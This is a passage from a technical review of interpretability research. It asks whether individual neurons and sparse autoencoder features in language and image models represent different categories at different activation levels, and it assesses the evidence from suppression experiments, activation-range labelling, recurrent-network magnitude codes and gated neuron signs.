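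In their suppression experiments, the researchers exclude a feature if it is active on fewer than 10 per cent of a category's inputs, but they don't mention such a threshold for the separability score. A permutation baseline would show how much of each score comes from chance.

They also found that sparser SAEs score higher. The AG-News score was 0.71 for a 65k SAE with about 93 active features per input and 0.63 for one with about 197. They conclude that sparsity makes categories more distinct. But in a sparser SAE, each feature is active on fewer inputs, so more features may qualify for the automatic score of 1, and the rest are scored on smaller samples. Both effects would raise the average even if activation levels separated the categories no better.

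### Suppressing a category according to its probability

Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove a category by reducing activations according to how likely they are to come from that category. They call this method Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, or APP. For an activation a, they calculate this probability, π(a), with Bayes' rule, treating all the categories as equally common. If a is within 2.5 standard deviations of the target category's mean, they multiply it by 1 − π(a), and otherwise they leave it unchanged. For example, if a is 10 and falls within this range, and π(a) is 0.6, the activation becomes 4.

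APP would be almost the same as range masking if the categories occupied separate bands. The probability would be close to 1 throughout the target's band, so every activation there would become almost zero. The methods differ only when categories share levels. For example, if four categories had identical distributions, APP would reduce every activation in the range by a quarter, whereas range masking would set them all to zero.

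The researchers measured selectivity as the loss of accuracy on the target category minus the average loss on the other categories. This table shows the difference for Gemma in percentage points, averaged over the five datasets.

| Method | Hidden-state components | 65k SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-neuron masking | 11 | 28 |
| Range masking | 11 | 31 |
| Adaptive dampening | 9 | 32 |
| APP | 16 | 41 |
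| AURA | 6 | 44 |

APP was more selective with SAE features than with components in 38 of 40 comparisons, which covered the four Gemma SAEs, the five datasets and two measures (accuracy and the probability of the correct label). Both exceptions came from the same 16k SAE on parts of speech.

But results from AURA, an earlier method, show that this advantage doesn't depend on bands. AURA uses AUROC to select neurons that tend to be more active for the target, then multiplies each one's activations by a fixed factor, so it treats high and low activations of the same neuron alike. AURA was also more selective with SAE features than with components in all 40 comparisons, and its average in the 65k SAE was slightly better than APP's. Much of the benefit must come from choosing the right features. The exact activation level seems to matter more in hidden-state components, where APP did better than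 AURA, although multiplying a component by a small factor is an odd edit when its usual value is far from zero.

Range masking gives more direct evidence of overlap. In the 65k SAE, masking one part of speech reduced accuracy by 68 points on that part of speech and by 62 on the others. If the masked features had separate bands, the other parts of speech should have been affected very little. APP reduced accuracy by 58 points on the target part of speech and by 28 on the others. The comparison between the two methods isn't perfectly controlled, because APP can act on every neuron, while range masking acts only on those with high activations for the target.

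In the DeepSeek model, greater selectivity also came with a larger increase in perplexity on ordinary text. Applying APP to SAE features raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1, compared with 0.03 to 0.27 for hidden-state components. For Gemma's 65k SAE in the table, the increases were at most 0.34.

The separability score helps predict selectivity. Across models and datasets, its correlation with the average selectivity of the four methods other than whole-neuron masking was 0.77. But the correlation was still 0.66 for whole-neuron masking, which ignores activation levels, so separation between levels can't be the only reason the score predicts selectivity.

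### How specific features are at each level

When researchers choose an activation level and check what the inputs at that level have in common, the results mostly support the pure-top pattern. Bricken and colleagues found an early example in a feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of those that activated the feature. It accounted for 25 per cent of the tokens that barely activated the feature and 98 per cent of those that activated it above 5. Arabic was therefore heavily over-represented even at the lowest levels, but only high activation reliably indicated that a token was Arabic.

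Bricken and colleagues chose that feature partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically. For a broader check, they divided the activation range of each feature or neuron into 11 equal intervals. An annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on how well the examples in them fitted an overall explanation, without knowing whether the examples came from a feature or an MLP neuron. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. Examples from higher intervals fitted the explanations better than those from lower ones.

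They suggest that a feature's direction may be slightly wrong. This would produce the pure-top pattern, just as one large weight and several small ones do in a neuron. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues later applied SAEs to Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Paulo and Belrose cite that work in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) as another case where the lowest activations were the hardest to interpret.

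Paulo and Belrose tested this in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, using SAEs trained on the outputs of its MLP blocks. They divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups, or deciles, and showed a human or a language model five short texts. Four activated the feature at levels from the same decile, and the task was to pick out the one that didn't activate it at all. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Humans succeeded 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent in the highest deciles. Language models also did better with higher deciles, by up to 20 points, but remained well above chance in the lowest.

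A second version of the test comes closer to distinguishing separate bands from a feature that is pure only at the top of its activation range. Llama 3.1 70B was given five texts that all activated the feature and had to find the one from a different activation decile.

| Four texts from | One text from | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest decile | Lowest decile | 51% |
| Low decile | High decile | About 13% |
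| Chance level | | 20% |

If each category had its own band, the odd text should stand out in both directions, because even four texts from a low band would share something that a text from a high band lacked. If the categories were completely mixed, accuracy should be near 20 per cent in both directions. The pure-top pattern predicts the observed asymmetry. Four texts from the top share a meaning, so a text from the bottom often looks out of place. Four texts from the bottom have less in common, so a text from the top doesn't stand out. It may even look like the most typical example of the feature, which would explain why Llama chose it less often than chance.

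These results are averages over many features, so a few features with real bands could exist. The asymmetry also doesn't prove that the lower activations come from unrelated categories, because a feature with one meaning and some noise at low levels would give the same result.

Sometimes a feature's lower activations have a broader meaning related to that of its highest activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a model that sorts news by topic. One feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, and between 1.58 and 2.02 on text about troops, attacks and international conflict more generally. Another feature activates most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle, but only some of its lower activations relate to spacecraft. Neither feature has a separate, equally clear meaning at its lower levels.

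A feature's meaning can stay clear well below its highest activation levels. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in SmolLM2-135M that activates on documentation inside Python code throughout its top seven activation deciles. In the lower deciles, it activates in diverse contexts. The feature came from a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE that predicts an MLP block's output from its input.

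Quirke and colleagues tried to remove the mixed low activations by training versions of sparse autoencoders whose features could only be on or off. If activation levels had been distinguishing categories, removing them should have made features harder to explain, unless training gave those categories separate features. Instead, the average feature became easier to explain. The on/off versions reproduced the original model less accurately, however, so the levels had carried some useful information. The mixing also seemed to move into frequently active features. One on/off feature with no recognisable meaning was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no feature in the ordinary version was active on more than 10 per cent. When the researchers gave frequently active features more weight, the on/off versions were slightly harder to explain than the ordinary ones.

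## Describing what each activation level responds to

Researchers can also start from an activation level and ask what the inputs at that level have in common, which estimates P(c | a) directly. In image networks, lower levels mostly contain vaguer or weaker versions of whatever activates the neuron most, though some neurons respond to something different at lower levels. In language models, a neuron's top level often includes inputs on unrelated topics.

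This approach can easily produce bands that aren't there. Suppose a describer reads 20 texts from each level and labels the level with the most common topic. If there are ten equally common topics, all unrelated to activation, neighbouring levels will get the same label only about one time in ten. A study therefore needs a control that shows which labels the same procedure gives when level and content are unrelated.

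### Five activation ranges in an image network

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) labelled the activation ranges of neurons in a ResNet18 trained to recognise places. These neurons are channels in a convolutional layer, not MLP neurons or hidden-state components. Each channel applies the same weights at every position in an image and has a separate activation for each.

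The images came from ADE20K, a dataset with outlines for objects, scenes, colours and other concepts. For each neuron, the procedure was:

1. Record the activation at every position in every image, and drop the zeros.
2. Divide the remaining activations into five clusters with k-means, which puts each value in the cluster with the nearest mean. Each cluster is therefore an unbroken interval.
3. For each interval, mark the set of positions M where the activation falls inside it.
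4. Search for a formula of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, whose outlined area S best matches M.

The match score is the intersection of the two areas divided by their union:

|M ∩ S| / |M ∪ S|

A formula's score is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced formulas of this kind in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, but only for the top 0.5 per cent of activations. Their search took more than an hour per neuron. La Rosa and colleagues cut this to under two minutes by first calculating an optimistic estimate of each formula's score, then skipping formulas that couldn't have the highest score.

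The table gives averages for ResNet18. A label is "unspecific" if it is one of a few vague formulas, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", that recur across many neurons.

| Activation range | Match score | Share of the range inside the label's area | Share of the label's area inside the range | Neurons with an unspecific label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
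| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The two middle columns estimate P(c | a in B) and P(a in B | c), counted over positions. If the categories had separate bands, both would be close to 100 per cent, but in the highest range they are 22 and 18 per cent. Some of the shortfall is probably technical, because activation maps are much coarser than the outlines and a neuron may respond to something ADE20K doesn't label.

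The match score is highest in the lowest range, at 0.27, but the 0.09 in the highest range could be much better evidence of a real match. Large ranges and labels get higher scores by chance. If a range contained a random third of all positions and a label covered half of the total area, the score would be 0.25. A random range and a label that each covered 2 per cent would score only 0.01.

As a control, La Rosa and colleagues ran the same procedure on an untrained network and got unspecific labels in all five ranges. Random activations thus lead to the same few labels at every level, so the search alone can't have produced the specific labels in the trained network's upper ranges. In DenseNet161, where they studied a layer without ReLU, the unspecific labels were in the middle range for 95 per cent of neurons and in the highest and lowest ranges for only 5 per cent each. The unspecific labels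 therefore belong to activations around zero, whichever range those fall in.

But the control doesn't show that the specific labels belong to separate levels. The search keeps only the best formula for each range, so each range could still get its own label even if the categories overlap heavily, as in the earlier neuron with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

### Related labels and unrelated ones

The labels in the upper ranges often become more specific as activation rises. For example, neuron 455 in ResNet18 responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts. Lower activations often come from the area around an object that activates the neuron strongly. Neuron 368, however, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. If this network has separate bands, they should appear in neurons like this one.

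La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31 per cent for the highest activations alone. The increase may not mean that neurons change category between levels, because a neuron with five labels has more chances to include an odd one. If each label independently had a 31 per cent chance of combining unrelated concepts, 84 per cent of neurons would have at least one such label, even if no category were confined to one level. Labels from the same neuron aren't independent, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgements are subjective, but the 85 per cent figure still doesn't show how many neurons resemble neuron 368.

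With the range divided more finely, into 10 or 15 clusters, several labels repeated across ranges and fewer than about 30 per cent were new. If the range contained ten narrow bands, most labels should have been new once there were enough clusters to separate the bands.

The network does use the lower activations. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time. Masking the lowest range changed the network's prediction for 9.7 per cent of images, and masking each of the others changed it for between 11.6 and 13.8 per cent. As with range masking in language models, however, this doesn't show that later layers distinguish one range from another.

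### Hand-labelled images at every level

Labeling inputs one at a time, without knowing how much they activate the neuron, also avoids the problem of random groups. The labels then can't depend on the level, so any pattern across levels has to come from the neuron.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, did this for a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. The neuron, a channel called 3b:379, responds to curves with a particular orientation. They sampled the same number of images from each interval of its activation before ReLU, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them into four groups. These are the images that were typical of each level:

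| Activation before ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Clear curves with the preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly rotated |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The groups separated cleanly by activation level, but the level mainly reflects how well a curve fits, so weak activations don't belong to a second category. The level also doesn't fully identify the curve. Activation falls off on both sides of the preferred orientation, so a curve rotated slightly left can produce the same value as one rotated slightly right.

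Strong activations are also very rare. The neuron is active in only 11 per cent of cases, and its activations become exponentially less common as they get stronger. Most images that would count as curves therefore seem to activate it weakly or not at all, although Cammarata and colleagues think labelling errors explain part of this. They also multiplied each activation level by its frequency to measure how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent. Much of the remaining 45 per cent came from images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, but tracing which parts of the images caused the activation revealed faint curves in many of them.

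In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They labelled more than 1,500 images for neurons in the last convolutional layer of its vision network. Three of these neurons show how the content changes with activation.

| Neuron | Strong activations | Weaker positive activations | Negative activations before ReLU |
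|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Photos, caricatures and effigies of him | Associates such as Mike Pence | Some musicians, video games, civil rights activists |
| Mental illness | Words such as "depression" and "psychology" | Sad or stressed faces, drugs | Sport, exercise, music events |
| A region of Africa | Flags and country names | People of African descent | Other countries' symbols, weapons |

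In the Trump neuron, more than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images with weaker activations are usually associated with the strong ones, so the levels are neither completely mixed nor divided into bands for unrelated categories. Images with negative activations look like a different category, but ReLU sets those activations to zero, so later layers can't tell these images apart by this neuron's output.

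The Africa neuron comes closest to having two bands. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for it and found a distinct change between medium and strong activations, which they hadn't seen in any other neuron they had studied closely. They suggest that a person's ethnicity appears in every photo of people but is weak evidence of a region, while flags are rare but strong evidence. If so, the neuron adds up evidence for a single topic, and the two levels come from weaker and stronger kinds of evidence.

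These plots estimate P(c | a) but not the hit rate, so most flags could still be among the far more common images with medium activations. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For the Trump neuron, they also went from category to activation, collecting photos of particular people and measuring how strongly the neuron responded to them. Photos of Trump produced the highest activations, and photos of people closely associated with him tended to come next.

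Goh and colleagues plotted neurons with a recognisable topic, so their results provide little evidence about how unrelated categories are distributed across a polysemantic neuron's activation levels. In a sample of 50 CLIP neurons, they judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6 per cent uninterpretable.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron that is more relevant to that question. Neuron 136 in the image classifier ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high levels and to dog-like animals at lower ones. This could be a real case of two categories with different typical activations, although the two may be somewhat related, since sled dogs appear in snow. Neuron 140 responds to birds at every level, but to different kinds at different levels.

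Even so, the levels needn't form separate bands. Oikarinen and Weng explain a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of the probabilities that various concepts are in the image. For neuron 136, the weights include 2.78 for snowmobiles, 2.60 for skis and 1.97 for sleds. If dogs have a smaller positive weight, faint or partly hidden snowmobiles could activate the neuron about as much as dogs do, as in the earlier neuron with weights of 2 and 1.

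### What the strongest examples leave out

A description of neuron 136 based on its strongest examples would include snow but leave out the dogs. To find out how much such descriptions leave out, Oikarinen and Weng set the neurons in ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

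| Images included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 100 has about eight times the effect of an average image, but there are so few of these images that together they account for less than 2 per cent of the effect. Popular description methods use only the top 15 or the top 100. The strongest examples are more informative in late layers, where the top 10 per cent of images account for 39 per cent of the effect, compared with 12 per cent in the first layer.

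*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2025) reports a related experiment with synthetic data, in which moderate activations of the output neurons gave information about the preceding layer that the strongest activations didn't. Moderate activations can help expose a concept that the network has associated with a category only because the two occur together in the training data. Such an association would make the middle level informative even though that level has no category of its own.

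Descriptions of language-model neurons can fail even to identify the neurons that matter for a category. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for MLP neurons. On most tasks, intervening on neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as intervening on random ones. For numerical expressions, choosing neurons by description worked better than chance, but much worse than choosing the neurons whose activations correlated best with the pattern in question. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

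### Unrelated topics in the top one per cent

Describing more levels won't help if the top level itself contains several categories. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, looked for this in MLP neurons from GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and in some SAE features. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. Run the model on web texts of 512 tokens each, average the neuron's activation over each text, and sample 1,000 texts from across the top 1 per cent.
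2. Turn each text into a vector with a separate language model, and use k-means to group the vectors into five clusters by content.
3. Show Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most strongly activating texts in each cluster, with the most active words marked, and ask for a short description.

These are groups of similar texts, whereas the clusters in the ResNet18 study are ranges of activation. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, so a low score means that the neuron responds to varied content. One GPT-2 XL neuron scored 0.38, and human raters gave it 0.40 on a scale where low values also mean varied content. All five descriptions of an SAE feature in Google's Gemma concerned time, so dividing texts into five groups doesn't always produce varied descriptions.

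If the highest activations formed a band for one category, the five descriptions should be related. As a baseline, Kopf and colleagues calculated the same score for randomly assigned descriptions. Real descriptions were usually much more alike than random ones, except in Llama. The preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports that Llama's scores were often close to the random baseline. Taken at face value, this means the top 1 per cent of a Llama neuron's activations can contain topics as different as those from different neurons, which is strong evidence against a single band at the top.

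That conclusion depends on whether the neuron responds to all five topics. Kopf and colleagues tested this for 60 neurons in each model. They had Gemini write ten texts for each description and calculated the AUROC between those texts and 1,000 others.

| Model | Best of the five descriptions | Average of all five | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

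The last column follows from the other two. With only ten texts per description, the best of five meaningless descriptions would average about 0.61, so both models have at least one description that does better than chance. But the other four Llama descriptions don't predict activation at all. They may differ because the texts have different subjects rather than because the neuron responds to different things. In GPT-2 XL the other four are somewhat better than chance, so its neurons give stronger evidence of several categories in the top 1 per cent.

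Kopf and colleagues also shuffled the texts between clusters and swapped descriptions between neurons, and each change lowered the AUROC to near 0.5. These controls show that the descriptions depend on the real clusters, but they don't test whether the clusters have different activation levels. The top 1 per cent covers a wide range of values, so two topics could still occupy separate parts of it. Comparing the activations of the five clusters would be a simple way to check.

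Another experiment on GPT-2 XL gives indirect evidence about the whole range. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* repeats the procedure with texts from each quarter of the activation distribution instead of the top 1 per cent. The scores fell at lower levels, and the researchers conclude that stronger activations give better descriptions. But a perfect description of a low band should produce texts with low activations, and therefore an AUROC well below 0.5. For example, if the lowest quarter contained only months, texts about months would activate the neuron less than three quarters of other texts do and fall in the same range as the rest, giving an AUROC of 0.125.

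| Source of the descriptions | Expected with separate bands | Expected with complete mixing | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Second quarter | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Third quarter | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Highest quarter | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The measurements show nearly complete mixing in the lower three quarters and moderately less at the top. Pichat and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same model, but they examined only the 100 strongest tokens in the first two layers, while these measurements cover the full activation range in layers 0, 20 and 40.

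Inaccurate descriptions would also move every value towards 0.5, so the lower quarters could have categories that Gemini failed to recognise. Averaging over 512 tokens could also hide bands, because one token with an activation of 50 raises a text's average as much as 50 tokens with an activation of 1. Testing individual tokens would avoid that problem.

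## Networks that separate contents by level or by sign

Some trained networks keep different contents at different values of the same quantity. The clearest case is a small recurrent network that stores the items of a sequence at different magnitudes. The nearest equivalent in language models is an MLP neuron whose activation can be strongly positive for one kind of input and strongly negative for another.

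### Storing a sequence at different magnitudes

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, followed by a start marker, and then repeat the symbols in order. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and carries a single vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so this vector has to contain the whole sequence by the time the marker arrives. The vector had between 48 and 1,024 components, depending on the network, and even the smallest networks repeated 95 per cent of sequences without a mistake.

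The smallest networks appear to work as follows:

1. Each symbol has its own direction in the hidden state, and the direction is the same wherever the symbol occurs in the sequence.
2. Gates control how much each new symbol changes the state. They close gradually, so later symbols enter at smaller and smaller scales.
3. When the network begins to repeat the sequence, the first symbol has the largest scale, so the output layer picks it.
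4. The network receives its own output as the next input and removes that symbol's contribution from the state. The second symbol then has the largest scale, and the process repeats.

An invented example shows how two numbers can hold three items this way. The directions are again (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. Suppose the sequence is green, red, blue and the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

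| Step | State | Closest direction | Contribution to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.405, 0.861) | Green | 1 × green |
| 2 | (0.095, −0.009) | Red | 0.1 × red |
| 3 | (−0.005, −0.009) | Blue | 0.01 × blue |

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace individual symbols inside the hidden state. They learned one vector E for each symbol and a scale s for each position, and then added

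s × (E for the new symbol − E for the old symbol)

If the network stores position as magnitude, it should now repeat the sequence with only that symbol changed. The table shows how often this edit produced the intended output, compared with two other edits based on the assumption that each position, or each pair of neighbouring symbols, has its own set of directions.

| Components in the hidden state | Directions for each position | Directions for each pair | Magnitude |
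|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The magnitude edit also works in the largest networks, where each position has its own directions, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses magnitudes. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales can imitate the way the larger networks close their gates. The evidence that the smallest networks use magnitudes also includes the failure of the other two edits and a decoding experiment. Neither a linear decoder nor an MLP could recover the whole sequence from the state in one step, but a decoder that identified one symbol, subtracted its contribution and moved on to the next was 98 per cent accurate.

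The small and large networks probably differ because the small ones lack the space to give every combination of 30 symbols and nine positions its own direction. That would take 270 directions, while the magnitude code takes only 30.

This is causal evidence that a network can use magnitude to keep contents apart, which range masking can't provide. But the code differs from activation bands. Magnitude encodes a symbol's position in the sequence, while direction encodes which symbol it is. Each component of the state also contains the sum of all the symbols' contributions. The network also can't reach the third symbol until it has removed the first two, which suits a task that always repeats items in order.

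Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, because language models represent many features in a limited hidden state, but they didn't test this. Their result is about directions in small networks trained on one artificial task, so it isn't evidence that single neurons in a language model have bands.

### Two bands either side of zero

Zero is the easiest boundary for a network to use. If feature A adds its strength to a hidden-state component and feature B subtracts its own, the component is positive whenever only A is present and negative whenever only B is present, however weak they are. No pair of positive weights can separate the two features this way.

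Later layers can also read the sign with just two ReLU units, one with a positive weight that responds only to A and one with a negative weight that responds only to B. Detecting a middle band takes extra units. Dividing the hidden state by its size doesn't change any signs, so that step of normalisation can't move an activation from one band to the other. Like other bands, positive and negative bands fail when both features are present. With A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, the component is 0.3, as it would be for a weak A alone.

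Whether an MLP neuron can do the same depends on its activation function. ReLU never gives a negative output, and two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU, never go below about −0.17 and −0.28. Gated neurons don't have this limit, because u, the second of their two weighted sums, can be negative:

a = SiLU(g) × u

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain that a strong activation usually requires a large positive gate value, g, while the sign of u, the value that SiLU(g) multiplies, determines the sign of the activation. For example, let g = x_A + x_B and u = x_A − x_B. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation, SiLU(g) · u, is about x_A² when only A is present and about −x_B² when only B is present.

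More generally, the product can be rewritten as:

g × u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

In a gated neuron, inputs that match the sum of the gate's weight vector and the other weight vector push the activation up, and inputs that match the gate's vector minus the other push it down. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. They report that the two input directions are roughly at right angles, as expected if the two weight vectors have similar lengths. The two signs can therefore respond to unrelated inputs, whereas in a neuron without a gate, the input direction that lowers the sum most is exactly opposite to the one that raises it most.

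However, the neuron's positive and negative activations share one output vector, so a negative activation suppresses whatever a positive one promotes.

Gated neurons are negative about as often as they are positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share of positive activations in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, using text in seven languages. The average share was within 0.002 of one half in every layer.

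A layer could average about a half even if each neuron only ever took one sign, because the choice of sign is arbitrary. Reversing both a neuron's u weights and its output vector leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But if the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer each had one randomly chosen sign, the average would typically differ from a half by 0.004. The average is within 0.002 of a half in every layer, which suggests that few neurons are entirely one-sided. This doesn't show that both signs reach high levels, since many of the activations could be close to zero.

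### What each sign responds to

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research group Transluce described positive and negative activations separately for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected the texts with the most positive and the most negative activations for each neuron and had a language model describe each set. One neuron seems to separate west from east by sign. Its most negative examples mention places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound, while its most positive ones include "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

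Choi and colleagues say that the two signs are often related, but don't report how often they aren't. One could make a simple estimate from their descriptions by measuring how similar each neuron's two descriptions are and comparing the result with descriptions paired at random from different neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze's case studies of OLMo-7B also include neurons whose positive and negative activations represent related categories. One neuron activates negatively when a time expression is likely but the model isn't yet predicting "when", which promotes "when". It activates positively when neither "when" nor a time expression is likely, which suppresses "when" further. The categories are related because the two signs distinguish whether a time expression is likely. In many of the neurons they studied, one sign also reached much higher levels than the other, and the stronger side was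 often easier to interpret. They chose neurons from the last few layers that they expected to be interpretable, so these examples can't show how common either pattern is.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies a model with mostly zero weights and describes an MLP neuron whose highest and lowest values fall on less obviously related words. Before the activation function, the neuron's average value is −2.0. The highest values, from 3.5 to 3.9, are mostly on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". The lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, are mostly on "is" and "are".

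This neuron has no gate, and its GELU almost completely removes the second group. An input of −7 gives an output of almost zero, and the average input of −2 gives about −0.05. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same output from this neuron for "is" as for an ordinary word, much as with the negative side of Goh and colleagues' image neurons.

Transcoders provide indirect evidence that models use both signs of gated neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose input and output directions closely match those of a single neuron. In one large transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the matched neurons had a median of two such features, generally one for each sign. The transcoder needs both to reproduce the neuron's contribution, because a feature's activation can't be negative. Both signs therefore help to reproduce the layer's output, but the two features could still represent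 opposite ends of one topic.

Biological neurons can have a similar arrangement, although a firing rate can't be negative. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) recorded 453 neurons in area V1 and 394 in area V4 of macaques, from two animals per area. They trained neural networks to predict each neuron's responses, kept the 443 and 205 neurons that the networks predicted well, and used the networks to screen 1.2 million images. Many neurons fired at a moderate baseline rate, increased their firing for one visual feature and reduced it for a different one. The same pattern appeared in the primary and lateral visual areas of mice. Activity changed gradually and roughly linearly between the two features, so the neurons had two distinct extremes but no gap between bands.

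### Several categories on one side of zero

Training can produce a code in which magnitude matters, as in the recurrent networks, and the sign of a gated neuron's activation can separate two contents. A neuron that responds to ten categories would still need several bands on the same side of zero to separate them, and the evidence for such bands is much weaker.

After a neuron's activations are split by sign, each side can still respond to several kinds of input. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easy it was to tell apart the examples that activate different neurons or features. With only the strongest examples from each sign, neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features. With examples from across the activation range, the neurons scored noticeably lower, and the examples within a single sign formed several coherent clusters. The lower scores fit the pure-top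 pattern, but separate bands could also produce them, because sampling across the range would combine examples from different bands.

The weights of gated neurons also suggest that many categories share the same side of a neuron's activation range. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split each neuron's gate weights into directions associated with particular words, then had a language model write texts matching each direction. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, texts for 71 per cent of the directions produced higher activations than neutral texts, compared with 25 per cent for a random baseline. Removing one direction from the weights selectively reduced the neuron's response to the corresponding examples. The neuron therefore responds to these categories through different input directions, and they need not produce different activation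 levels.

One of Gerstner and Schütze's neurons comes closer to having two levels on the same side of zero. Its strongest negative activations have no obvious connection to the word "again", but some weaker ones occur where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". The strong activations come from a large positive gate and a negative u, while the weaker ones come from a positive u and a slightly negative gate, for which SiLU gives a small negative value.

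Even here, there is little reason to expect later layers to treat the groups differently, because any negative activation of this neuron promotes "again", and a stronger one promotes it more.

The best evidence of structure within one side of zero comes from the gate's values before the activation function. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neurons for which the distribution of these values is far from bell-shaped, with much of the irregularity below zero. These neurons can give very different values to similar inputs. The separation is especially strong for grammatical words such as determiners and prepositions, where similar inputs get distinct negative values.

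Kong and colleagues then set every negative gate value to zero in the 1 per cent of neurons with the least bell-shaped distributions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this damaged grammar much more than the same edit to the 40 per cent of neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, although both edits made ordinary text about equally hard to predict. On eight tests of other abilities, errors rose by an average of about 11 percentage points after the edit to the larger group, compared with 4 after the edit to the smaller one.

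The experiment shows that the model uses negative gate values, but because it changes all of them at once, it can't show whether later layers distinguish one negative level from another. SiLU would also make some levels hard to tell apart, because its output falls to a minimum and then rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. Gate values of −0.6 and −2.3, for example, both become about −0.21.

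## What the cases share and what test would decide

Pichat and colleagues found categories mixed in GPT-2 XL, while Haider and colleagues reported distinct ranges in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. The two groups measured different things, so their conclusions are less opposed than they sound. The last column of the table covers Fereidouni and colleagues' comparison of hidden-state components and SAE features.

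| | GPT-2 XL | BERT, GPT-2 and Llama | Gemma and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons measured | MLP neurons in the first two of 48 layers | Hidden-state components, mostly in the penultimate layer | Hidden-state components and SAE features |
| What one activation stands for | A token's average over many passages | One text, at the point where the model gives its label | One text or one word |
| Training on the category labels | No | BERT and GPT-2 yes, Llama no | No |
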